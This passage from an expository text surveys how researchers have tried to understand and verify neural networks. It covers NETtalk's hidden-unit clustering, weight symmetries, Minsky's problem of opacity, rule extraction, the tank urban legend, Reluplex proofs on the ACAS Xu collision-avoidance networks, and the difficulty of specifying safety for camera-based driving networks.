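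The analysis also gave predictions that further simulations could test. To find out when the agent decides what the object is, Beer swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different heights. The agent responded to the new shape after an early swap and to the original after a late one. In between, the result varied with the starting position, so there was no single moment of decision. The behaviour does not require a part of the network that stores the answer "circle", which an engineer might look for.

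This analysis of 14 neurons took 35 journal pages, even though Beer had every equation and could stop the object wherever he liked. Thompson and Layzell had neither advantage. The method carries over to other small networks of this kind, but each one needs new maps. A network with thousands of neurons would have far too many dimensions to draw, unless the analyst could first find a simpler description.

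### Evolved robots since 2025

Evolutionary robotics is still mainly a research field, and the reality gap remains one of its main problems. In his Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Robots Need Some Education*, Van Diggelen (2025) writes that the field can seem infeasible to engineers. He blames this partly on a lack of experiments with real robots and on studies of virtual creatures in unrealistic surroundings.

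Researchers now often evolve a robot's body along with its controller. A robot that inherits a new combination of body parts needs a controller to match, so it has to learn to move before anyone can judge its design. Van Diggelen found that this learning can make evolution worse by helping two kinds of body spread through the population: simple ones that learn quickly, and ones that benefit from errors in the simulator.

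This makes it less certain that learning will help evolved robots cross the reality gap. Floreano and Urzelai's robots used learning to adjust to a real body, but a robot that learns only in simulation can also get better at exploiting the simulator's mistakes. In response, Van Diggelen provides a standard set of evolved robots for comparing learning algorithms, and gives rules of thumb for limiting the effect of the gap. He also ran most of his controllers and learning methods on real hardware. These tools help researchers choose a learning method that works on many bodies, including ones whose workings nobody has analysed.

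## NETtalk: a trained network that reads aloud

Floreano and Urzelai's robots adjusted their own weights as they drove around, and nobody told them the right action at any moment. Many neural networks learn instead from examples that come with the right answer. NETtalk, a famous early one, learned to pronounce written English this way. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) describe how they built it and what they found when they looked inside.

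English spelling is a good test because it mixes rules with exceptions. The letter "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". DECtalk, a commercial speech system of the time, looked up common and irregular words in a table and applied pronunciation rules to the rest. NETtalk had to handle both the rules and the exceptions with a single set of weights.

### From letters to speech sounds

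Text moves through a window seven letters wide, one letter at a time. The network has to give the sound of the middle letter, using the three letters on each side as context. When the "c" of "cat" reaches the middle, the right answer is the sound k.

The network has three layers:

- There are 203 input units, in seven groups of 29. Each group has one unit for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. Only one unit in a group is on at a time.
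- The 80 hidden units lie between the input and the output. Each adds up the weighted signals from the inputs and turns the total into a value between 0 and 1.
- Of the 26 output units, 21 describe the sound or pause, for example whether the speaker makes it with the lips. The other five mark stress and syllable boundaries.

Every input connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to every output. Each unit also has an adjustable threshold, so the total number of weights is

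203 × 80 + 80 × 26 + (203 + 80 + 26) = 18,629

The program picks the speech sound whose code best matches the outputs, and DECtalk's synthesizer makes it audible.

The output code is a distributed representation, which means that each sound uses several units and each unit helps to encode many sounds. Three of the units are enough to show how this works (a stop is a sound that briefly blocks the air):

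| Sound | Voiced | Made with the lips | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, as in "bet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p, as in "pet" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d, as in "debt" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v, as in "vest" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No single unit stands for b. If the first unit gets stuck at 0, b turns into p, which is at least a similar sound. Three on-or-off units can also encode up to eight sounds in combination, but only three if each sound has its own unit.

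The disadvantage is that changing the first unit affects b, d and v together. An engineer could correct a single rule in a symbolic system, but here no unit is used only for b.

People can read these output units because Sejnowski and Rosenberg decided what each one stands for. Nobody decided that for the 80 hidden units.

### What it learned

Training started from small random weights. For each letter, the program compared the 26 outputs with the correct ones. It then used back-propagation, working backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. After every word, it adjusted all the weights to reduce the error.

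One training text was a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a first grader. At first the network produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. It then produced nonsense that had the rhythm of separate words. Listeners could understand its speech after it had gone through the text ten times.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained networks on the 1,000 most common English words and then on a dictionary of 20,012 words. Their main results were:

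| Test | Correct sounds |
|---|---|
| The child's 1,024 words, after 50 passes | 95% |
| 439 more words from the same child, without further training | 78% |
| 1,000 common words, network with no hidden units | 82% |
| 1,000 common words, network with 120 hidden units | 98% |
| Whole dictionary, after training only on the 1,000 words | 77% |
| Whole dictionary, after five passes through it | 90% |

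These are percentages of sounds. People sometimes report them as percentages of words, which makes the network seem better than it was. If errors fell at random, a network that got 95% of sounds right would pronounce only about 74% of six-sound words correctly.

To do as well as it did, the network had to learn regularities in English spelling rather than simply memorise the words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that they could change every weight at random by up to 0.5 with little effect, so about four bits were enough to specify each weight. That comes to roughly 80,000 bits for the standard network, while the dictionary took up nearly 2,000,000.

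NETtalk was not the best way to build a speech system, though. In *Connectionist explanation*, Verschure cites a 1987 comparison in which it did fairly poorly against programs that used letter-to-sound rules, even those without a dictionary of exceptions. NETtalk's advantage was that the same network could have learned any other language with the same letters and sounds, without anyone writing new rules.

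### Vowels and consonants in the hidden layer

For any letter, about 20% of the hidden units were strongly active. A few units were easy to describe, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore studied the units together. They listed 79 pairs of a letter and a sound, such as "c" pronounced as k. For each pair, they calculated each hidden unit's average activity, which gave a list of 80 numbers. A program then joined the most similar lists into groups, and those groups into larger ones, until it had built a tree.

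The tree's main division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Vowel pairs with the same letter tended to cluster together, while consonants clustered more by how similar they sounded.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from some details. No one could match a unit in one network with a unit that did the same job in another. They concluded that researchers should look for what networks have in common in groups of units rather than in single units or connections.

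This is a real abstraction because it leaves out the individual weights and still holds for all three networks. But it does not explain how the network produces the soft "c" in "city".

Verschure disputes how much the tree reveals, because the designers' code for the outputs already separates vowels from consonants. Every vowel turns on a unit for height (high, medium or low), but almost no consonant does. Consonants use units such as "stop" and "nasal" instead. All three networks had to produce this code, so it is unsurprising that they all learned the distinction. In his view, anyone could have found it by rearranging the table of sounds, without training a network.

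Verschure slightly overstates the separation between vowels and consonants. He counts "labial" and "front 1" as different features, but in NETtalk one unit stands for both, and vowels and consonants share all six units for position in the mouth. His main point still holds, because the height units alone are nearly enough to tell the two apart, but that point doesn't account for the smaller branches of the tree. The input code identifies letters and the output code describes sounds, but neither explains why the network would group vowels by letter and consonants by sound, so it must have learned this from English spelling.

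Verschure compares NETtalk with a network that Gorman and Sejnowski trained to tell metal cylinders from rocks by their sonar echoes. The sonar network's inputs were the strengths of the echo at different frequencies, with no letters or other familiar categories. Gorman and Sejnowski could not give the hidden units simple labels, and found that one unit could encode several features and even several strategies. Verschure concludes that researchers can interpret a network in symbolic terms only if its designers first described the task in those terms. Two networks are too few to establish this, but the comparison is a good reason to check the training data before crediting a network with a discovery.

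### Why weights cannot be copied one at a time

Part of the reason that the three networks had different weights is purely mathematical. Take a small network with one input x and three hidden units:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x) + v₃ tanh(w₃x)

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights into the hidden units, and v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the weights out of them. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

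The order of the three terms does not affect their sum, so swapping two units along with their weights does not change the function the network computes. Three units can be ordered in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways.

The signs can also change. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of both w₁ and v₁ leaves the first term as it was. Each of the three units can have its signs either way, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. In total there are 6 × 8 = 48 different settings of the weights that compute the same function. For n units the number is n! × 2ⁿ, provided that every unit contributes something and no two are duplicates or mirror images. (If units have thresholds, the threshold changes sign as well.)

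Suppose network A has incoming weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and outgoing weights 3, 1 and −2. When x is 1, its output is about 1.21. Network B is the same but with the first two units swapped, so its incoming weights are −1, 2 and 0.5 and its outgoing weights are 1, 3 and −2. Its output for the same input is also about 1.21.

Now suppose an engineer copies the first incoming weight of A, which is 2, into the first position in B. The output of B jumps to about 2.93, because the first unit in B computes something different. Averaging can be just as harmful. If the engineer averages A with a copy in which the signs of the first unit's weights are reversed, 2 and −2 cancel, as do 3 and −3, and the first unit no longer contributes to the output. The output falls to about −1.69, although both networks gave 1.21 before averaging.

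NETtalk's units use an output curve that runs from 0 to 1, so reversing the signs of a unit's weights also requires changing the thresholds in the next layer, but the count is the same. For 80 hidden units, it is 80! × 2⁸⁰, or nearly 10¹⁴³.

The trained networks differed in more than order and sign. If those had been the only differences, Sejnowski and Rosenberg could in principle have matched up the units, but they could not. An engineer can copy a whole trained network into another machine, but nobody could take out the part of NETtalk that handles the soft "c" and put it into a different network.

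### Minsky's problem of opacity

Minsky thought the most serious limitation of networks was that nothing outside a network can access the knowledge in its weights, which he called the Problem of Opacity. He suspected that even the brain has little ability to access knowledge stored this way. Instead, he thought, some parts of the mind build rough models of what other parts do, mostly by observing them from outside.

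He expected opacity to limit learning as well as explanation. When a system's knowledge is spread over many weights, it is hard to tell which part led to a success. It is also hard to form a new hypothesis when the old ones exist only as numbers. He therefore expected such networks to work up to a point and then fail on larger problems, unless something made them simplify their knowledge and gather it into distinct concepts.

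Symbolic systems can be opaque too. Suppose an alarm should ring when at least two of four sensors, A, B, C and D, are on. One standard way to write this in logic is:

(A and B) or (A and C) or (A and D) or (B and C) or (B and D) or (C and D)

Anyone can read each term, but the expression doesn't make the idea of "at least two" clear. Written this way, "at least ten of twenty" would take 184,756 terms. Minsky uses expressions like the four-sensor one to show how a change of notation can hide a simple pattern. He argues that representations lose concepts of intermediate size when they are too distributed or too discrete, and that people need these concepts to find analogies and solve harder problems. XCON had a different fault, in that most of its rules made sense alone but interacted in unexpected ways.

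Minsky was right that opacity would last, since it is still a problem with language models.

His forecast about learning has held up less well. Today's language models have more than 100,000 times as many weights as NETtalk, and they learned to do far more than the networks of 1990. Back-propagation still works at that size. It calculates how much each weight contributed to an error without anyone having to state a hypothesis.

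However, Minsky conceded that such systems might grow large enough for practical purposes before they failed, and wrote that his argument was bad news only for people committed to networks with as little built-in structure as possible. He also allowed for networks that form clear concepts of their own. Large networks may have succeeded partly because they do this, and researchers have since found compact algorithms in the weights of some small networks. The simple prediction that opaque networks would soon stop improving was wrong, but learning at scale may still depend on the intermediate concepts he described.

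### Whether a working network explains anything

Psychologists had a further reason to care about opacity, because they wanted networks to explain how people think. Smolensky (1988) proposed in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the rules and symbols of traditional models approximately describe a finer level. One symbol in a symbolic program corresponds to the activity of many units, and one step, such as fetching an item from memory, corresponds to many small numerical operations. He compared this to physics, where classical mechanics describes large objects accurately but quantum mechanics gives the complete account.

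In NETtalk, the rule that "c" is soft before "e", "i" and "y" describes most of what a well-trained network does with that letter, although the rule appears nowhere inside the network. The rule also doesn't show that the network learned the soft "c" more slowly than the hard one. The reason may be how the weights were trained, since the hard "c" came up about twice as often and so had more influence on them.

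Smolensky thought that people need symbols. Scientists need to state what they know in a form that many people can access, check reliably and use without much experience. Engineers need the same from design knowledge. He also admitted that networks are "quite difficult to analyze" for the high-level properties that would help explain human abilities.

The psychologist Michael McCloskey objected in 1991 that a network which reproduces data is not yet a theory. A psychologist who owned a sealed box that read words as fast as a person and made the same mistakes would still have to explain how people read, and would also have to explain the box. Verschure also urges caution about good fits, citing work in which Dominic Massaro showed that one kind of network could imitate psychological models that contradict each other. If a network can fit either model, its success doesn't show which is right.

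Mark Seidenberg, who had helped build another network that learned to read words aloud, argued that such models can contribute to a theory when their behaviour follows from general principles, such as how they learn and represent words, that also apply to other tasks. This is a good answer to the claim that networks teach nothing. Such principles can help an engineer design another network, but they are less useful for predicting which words a particular network will get wrong.

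The philosopher Andy Clark thought that connectionists often build a model first and explain it afterwards, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did when they used clustering to explain NETtalk. Someone designing Marr's cash register would work in the opposite order.

In *Radical Artificial Intelligence*, Blank (1999) expected that for many complex problems there may be no description of the solution simpler than the solution itself. In those cases, he was willing to have researchers explain how a system developed rather than exactly how it works. He made an exception for military systems and for modules that have to connect to other systems. That is a large exception, because engineers build most complicated machines out of parts that have to connect.

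### Turning a network back into rules

Other researchers tried to recover rules from trained networks. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed a method that sorts a unit's incoming weights into groups of similar size. It treats the weights within a group as equal and drops any group too weak to matter. It then turns the remaining groups into rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true", the kind of concept that disappeared from the alarm example.

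Suppose a unit turns on when its total input is more than 3, and the weights for conditions A, B, C and D are 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1. The first three weights are nearly equal and the fourth is too small to affect the result, so the unit turns on when at least two of A, B and C are true. This rule matches the unit's output for all 16 combinations of the four conditions.

With weights of 3.1, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.7, the exact rule is "A, or all of B, C and D". The shorter rule "A" is easier to read and is right in 15 of the 16 combinations. An engineer has to choose between readability and fidelity, which is how closely the rules match the network. The choice hardly matters here, but for a unit with dozens of unequal weights, the exact rule could be too long to use.

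Joachim Diederich, writing in the same collection as Blank, summarises later results. Finding the shortest exact rules for a trained network is computationally hard in the worst case, and finding the best "M of N" rule is hard even for a single-layer network. He also reports that methods that examine a network's internals generally produced better rules than methods that learn only from its inputs and outputs.

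The rules are also no clearer than their conditions. Anyone who can read English would understand a rule about the letters next to a "c", but a rule about the strength of a sonar echo at 20 frequencies might not help much.

### The tank story

People often tell a story about tanks to illustrate the danger of trusting a network they don't understand. In one version, the US Army wants a network that can find camouflaged tanks in photographs. Researchers train it on half of their pictures, and it classifies the other half perfectly. When the Army tries its own pictures, the network does no better than chance. The researchers' pictures of tanks all came from cloudy days and their pictures without tanks from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

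This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to 1992. In some, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and in others the clue is the angle of the shadows or the way someone developed the film. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) already called it a "legend" in *What artificial experts can and cannot do*. It likely originated in a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about someone else's research.

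Researchers did do this kind of work at the time. According to O'Connor (2022), a US intelligence centre spent 1963 to 1966 trying to turn the Mark I Perceptron, an early neural network, into a tool for photo interpreters. *Detecting Tanks* also points to a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall as a possible source. Neither the project nor the paper establishes that a network mistook the weather for tanks.

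Fraser (1998) suspects that the story is untrue but uses it to argue that a trained network with more than a few dozen neurons is "virtually impossible to analyze". NETtalk had 80 hidden units, and the clustering shows that this claim is too pessimistic. The people in the story also don't need to analyse the network, because they can find the answer by looking at the photographs.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes Minsky's firsthand account of a similar case. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by music students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that one set had whole notes in a bottom corner of each page, where the other usually had four quarter notes. His friend checked and found that the perceptron had been using those notes.

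## Neural controllers for aircraft and cars: proof with named inputs, testing with camera input

Minsky's friend could find out which notes his perceptron was using because they were on the page. An engineer who lets a network control a vehicle needs to know beforehand what it will do. How much the engineer can establish depends largely on what the network's inputs mean. One experimental network for aircraft takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and researchers have proved statements about its behavior that hold for all input values in a given range. A network that steers a car from camera images takes thousands of brightness values instead, and nobody knows how to write "never hit a pedestrian" as a condition on those values.

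### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts, and a computer used these to produce a table scoring each possible instruction in each situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table covered 120 million situations and took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers had cut it to a 180th of its original size. Approving new computers for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted a version that would run on older ones. They estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit.

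They trained a neural network to reproduce the table. The network needed only 2.4 megabytes, but running it took 50 times as long as looking up an entry in the table. So they divided the table into 45 parts, according to the system's previous instruction and the time until the aircraft would lose their vertical separation, and trained a small network on each part. This version was slightly faster than the table because only one small network runs in each situation.

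Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for instructions called advisories. One advisory is "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The others are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees a second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees a second.

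In simulation, the first set of small networks allowed about 25% more near-collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty that the table added to "clear of conflict" when an alert was in progress and the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet. The penalty started abruptly at the edge of that region. Networks represent smooth changes more easily than sudden jumps, and trying to fit this jump caused errors elsewhere too. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to add it back afterwards. They also trained the networks to allow for adjustments that the system makes to its scores during use. The final version had nearly the same rate of near-collisions as the table, about 1.5 in 10,000 encounters, but it reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

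An engineer compressing a different table could use the same trick if there is a formula for the jump. Julian and colleagues had one because people had designed the penalty and knew where it applied.

### Splitting a network into straight pieces

Even ten million simulated encounters leave gaps between the situations tested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) covers these gaps with a method for proving that a network meets a requirement for every input in a range. The method searches for an input that violates the requirement. If it finds one, engineers can study the counterexample, and if it rules out every input in the range, the requirement is proven.

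The aircraft networks consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so it computes max(0, x). The graph of this function is two straight lines that meet at 0. Once we know which line each unit is on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard procedure, can determine whether any input meets a set of linear conditions.

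A very small network shows how this works. It has one input x, two ReLU units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The search looks for an x in that range that makes y greater than 1.5, and splits the problem on the first unit:

1. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0 and h₁ = x. Then −x cannot be positive, so h₂ = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
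2. If the first unit is off, x is at most 0 and h₁ = 0. Then h₂ = −x and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

Neither case allows a violation, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many values of x. Two units have four combinations of on and off, but two cases were enough because fixing the state of the first unit also determined the state of the second.

Each aircraft network has 300 ReLU units and therefore 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting as late as it can. It lets a unit's output temporarily disagree with its input and repairs the disagreement later. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the same small network by looking for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises y to 0.5. To match, it raises h₁ to 0.5 and then x to 0.5. The second unit now receives −0.5 and outputs 0,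 so everything agrees and the search ends without a split. (They describe the output of this network as always identical to its input, but that is true only when x is not negative. If x is −1, y is 1.)

On the aircraft networks, Reluplex split on a unit only after repairing it five times. After splitting on about 10% of the units, it could often determine the state of all the others. This is not guaranteed, because the general problem is NP-complete, as is compiling Rosenschein and Kaelbling's circuits.

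### Ten requirements for the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one. The lowest score marks the best advisory.

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
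| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is never the best advisory | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4. The same for an intruder straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
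| 6. For an intruder far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| 8. With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the advisory is "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. For a near intruder after a weak right turn, the advisory is a strong left turn | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
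| 10. For a distant intruder, in a different network from 6, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

When checking requirement 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. This confirmed a discrepancy that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Requirement 2 failed on far more networks. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable. They discovered that the requirement was stricter than necessary only when the networks violated it.

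Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors and corrected the calculation when the errors grew, but could not rule out that an error had affected a result.

These proofs predict behaviour without explaining the weights. Nobody needed to know what any of the 300 units represented, because the requirements cover only the inputs and outputs.

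### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Katz and colleagues defined "straight ahead and approaching" in requirement 3 with numbers. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. Its heading differs from the aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians (exactly opposite would be π, about 3.14). The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

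At those speeds, the two aircraft cover the 1,800 feet between them in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, a turn of 3 degrees a second comes far too late. The proof establishes that the network gives sensible advice in that situation, not that the aircraft will miss each other.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed each advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They started from every possible near-collision, with the two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time to check whether the networks' advisories could lead there from a safe distance.

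They rounded the positions, speeds and angles to a grid so that they only had to run the networks on a finite list of inputs. When they found a collision in the rounded version, they replayed it on the original networks and refined the grid if the collision disappeared.

Bak and Tran usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path and the networks turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the direction to the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

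The same quirk leaves a gap in requirement 3, which shows that people can write requirements slightly wrong even when named inputs make them possible to write. The condition "at least 3.10" excludes an intruder whose heading is one degree to the other side of exactly opposite, because that heading is about −3.12.

Random simulation would rarely have found some of these collisions. In encounters where the altitude difference was changing, Bak and Tran found an average of about one collision in 21 million simulations. They also proved in 32 minutes that the rounded version was safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof does not apply to the unrounded networks, but a manufacturer could install the rounded version instead.

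Simulations by Julian and colleagues found about the same risk with the networks as with the table, and in some encounters a fast intruder may be impossible to avoid. But a controller can still steer into another aircraft even if it meets nearly every requirement on a list.

### From camera pixels to steering

In 2016 the chip company NVIDIA used a neural network to steer a car on public roads. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes this end-to-end approach, in which one network covers the entire path from camera image to steering command. The team collected about 72 hours of driving and trained the network, which had about 250,000 weights, to reproduce the driver's steering when the car was keeping to its lane.

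A network trained only on good driving never learns to recover from a mistake, because its training data has no examples of the car out of position. The car therefore carried three cameras, with the left and right ones showing the road roughly as it would look if the car had drifted. The team paired these images with steering that would bring the car back in two seconds, and computed images for further shifts and rotations from them.

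To compute these images, they treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, an assumption much like Horswill's ground-plane constraint for Polly. This distorts cars, poles and trees, though they report that the distortion did not cause much trouble in training. But their simulator used the same method, so it was a poor test of whether the network had come to rely on the distortions, and driving on real roads was a better one.

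On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations, the driver took over about once every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles on a highway with no takeovers. These results are a decade old and do not show what current driving systems can do.

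Some of the design transferred easily. The network output one divided by the turning radius instead of a steering wheel angle, so the same command made sense in different cars. Bojarski and colleagues also found that the network's early layers responded to the outline of an unpaved road, although nobody had labelled road edges in the training data. When the picture showed a forest, the same layers showed mostly noise. This is some evidence that the network used the road, but it does not show how the outline affected the steering. They add that the network has no clean division between the parts that find features and the parts that steer.

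### What a pedestrian is in pixels

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For the aircraft, it can begin "if the intruder is less than 1,800 feet away", because distance is one of the inputs. A camera network has no input for whether a pedestrian is present, so a condition about pedestrians would have to pick out every combination of brightness values that shows one, including a child behind a parked car and a man carrying a ladder in the rain.

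*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked what the specification would be for a module that tells people from other objects. Defining a pedestrian by parts, such as a head, a torso and legs, would still require specifying each part in pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that nobody can do this for a leg either, and calls this a grounding problem. Harnad's dictionary has the same problem, because every definition in it leads only to more words.

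People use machine learning where they cannot write a precise definition, but then need one to verify the result. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses stop signs as an example. An exact description of a stop sign in pixels would itself be a program for detecting stop signs, so someone who could write it might not need the network.

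Researchers can still prove that small changes to a particular image do not change the answer. In symbols, for an image x* and a small distance ε, the requirement is

if d(x*, x) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x*)

where d measures how different two images are and f(x) is the network's answer for image x. If ε allows each brightness value to change by one step out of 255, the proof covers a huge number of images, but they all look the same to a person. A pedestrian in a dark coat who moves half a metre along a white wall changes many of the values by far more than that. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the usual way to approximate all realistic inputs is to put a small region like this around every training example, and training sets may contain hundreds of millions of examples.

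Xie and colleagues propose supplying the missing word, "stop sign", by training a second network to recognise stop signs. The rule becomes "if the second network detects a stop sign, the driving network must brake", which a computer can check because both parts refer to network outputs. But if snow covers a sign and the second network misses it, the driving network can drive past without breaking the rule. They recommend training the two networks on different data to make it less likely that both will miss the same sign.

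Another idea, from *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), is to use patterns of activity in a network's units as the conditions in a proof. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the paper reports proofs that no input with a given pattern can get the wrong label. These proofs covered a significant fraction of unseen test images. However, a person still has to establish that the pattern corresponds to what people mean by, for example, a seven.

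A simulator can also supply named quantities. Its programmer knows where every simulated pedestrian is, so *CAMUS* (2019) proposes including the simulator in the verification problem, which lets the requirement refer to a pedestrian's position. The guarantee covers only scenes the simulator can produce, so Jakobi's reality gap applies here too.

### One network or several modules

*Arguing Machines* (2017) contrasts end-to-end driving networks with modular systems, in which deep learning only interprets the scene and other components select the action. One module might output "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead", and another would then trigger braking.

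Bojarski and colleagues objected that engineers choose such intermediate steps because people find them easy to interpret, which does not guarantee the best driving. For example, a module that finds lane markings may work well but be of little use on a road without any. They expected a network trained on the whole task to eventually perform better and be smaller. Like Brooks, they did not want a designer to decide in advance which features of the world matter.

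That is a good reason to try the approach, but they did not test a modular system on the same roads. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports that the team itself set out to learn whether end-to-end driving could scale to production and outperform traditional methods.

The main argument for modules is that they make a system easier to check. After an accident, an investigator can tell whether the system failed to detect the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and failed to brake. The braking module also has named inputs, so engineers can state requirements for it and perhaps prove them, although any proof holds only if the detector is right. Engineers still have to test the detector, which remains the hard part.

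The two designs can overlap. *Arguing Machines* describes an end-to-end system that performed better when its developers added scene interpretation as a side task during training. People can read the outputs of such a task, but a correct pedestrian label does not prove that the steering depends on that label.

A manufacturer can also put a separate safety rule around either kind of system. Suppose a radar measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, and a simple program brakes when that distance falls to

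vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed of the car, t is the delay before it brakes and a is how hard it can brake. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7.5 metres per second squared, this comes to 3 + 15 = 18 metres. Engineers can check this rule thoroughly because it uses named quantities. It still depends on the radar, and it cannot help if someone steps out 10 metres ahead. No car can meet the requirement "never hit a pedestrian" in that situation, so a usable version would have to state when a collision is avoidable.

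Testing has to cover the rest, but serious accidents are rare. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles. Even if nobody dies during the tests, it needs to drive about 300 million miles, because at that death rate the chance of driving 300 million miles without a death is e⁻³, or about 5%. After a major change to the network, the earlier miles are weaker evidence. *CAMUS* also concludes that physical tests alone cannot show that a car will be safe in every situation.

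### What regulators want and what the tools can check

Aviation regulators want more than good test results. Engineers from Collins Aerospace explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that safety-critical functions need rigorous design and verification to win approval, and that developers have to show there are no unintended functions. In 2018 Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics unprecedented. For cars, the safety standard ISO 26262 sets requirements for how companies develop software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes accepting new kinds of specification for learned parts, as long as the specifications have a formal meaning and a computer can reason with them.

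The tools have become much more capable since Reluplex. The 2025 competition included 186 checks on the original aircraft networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, whereas Katz and colleagues had needed many hours for some checks on these networks. The competition also included far larger networks, up to VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as one aircraft network.

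Size is only part of the difficulty. The questions about VGGNet16 concern small changes to an image, in some cases to a single pixel. The tools also had more trouble with transformers, the type of network behind language models. Designers shrank the competition's vision transformers to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights to make verification feasible. These networks classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, the type that NVIDIA used, but even a method that handles larger networks needs a requirement to check.

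In one of the competition's problems, an aircraft taxis using a camera, and the designers avoid this difficulty by putting an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network takes four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. It then produces an image and a steering command. These inputs replace the pixels, and the first two have clear meanings, so engineers can write requirements about position and heading. However, the results apply only to runways as the generator draws them.

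The tools can also be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct answer and took away 150 for an incorrect one. In one set of problems, the networks violated every requirement but the counterexamples were hard to find, so any tool that claimed a proof probably had a bug.

### Adjusting a robot from the inside

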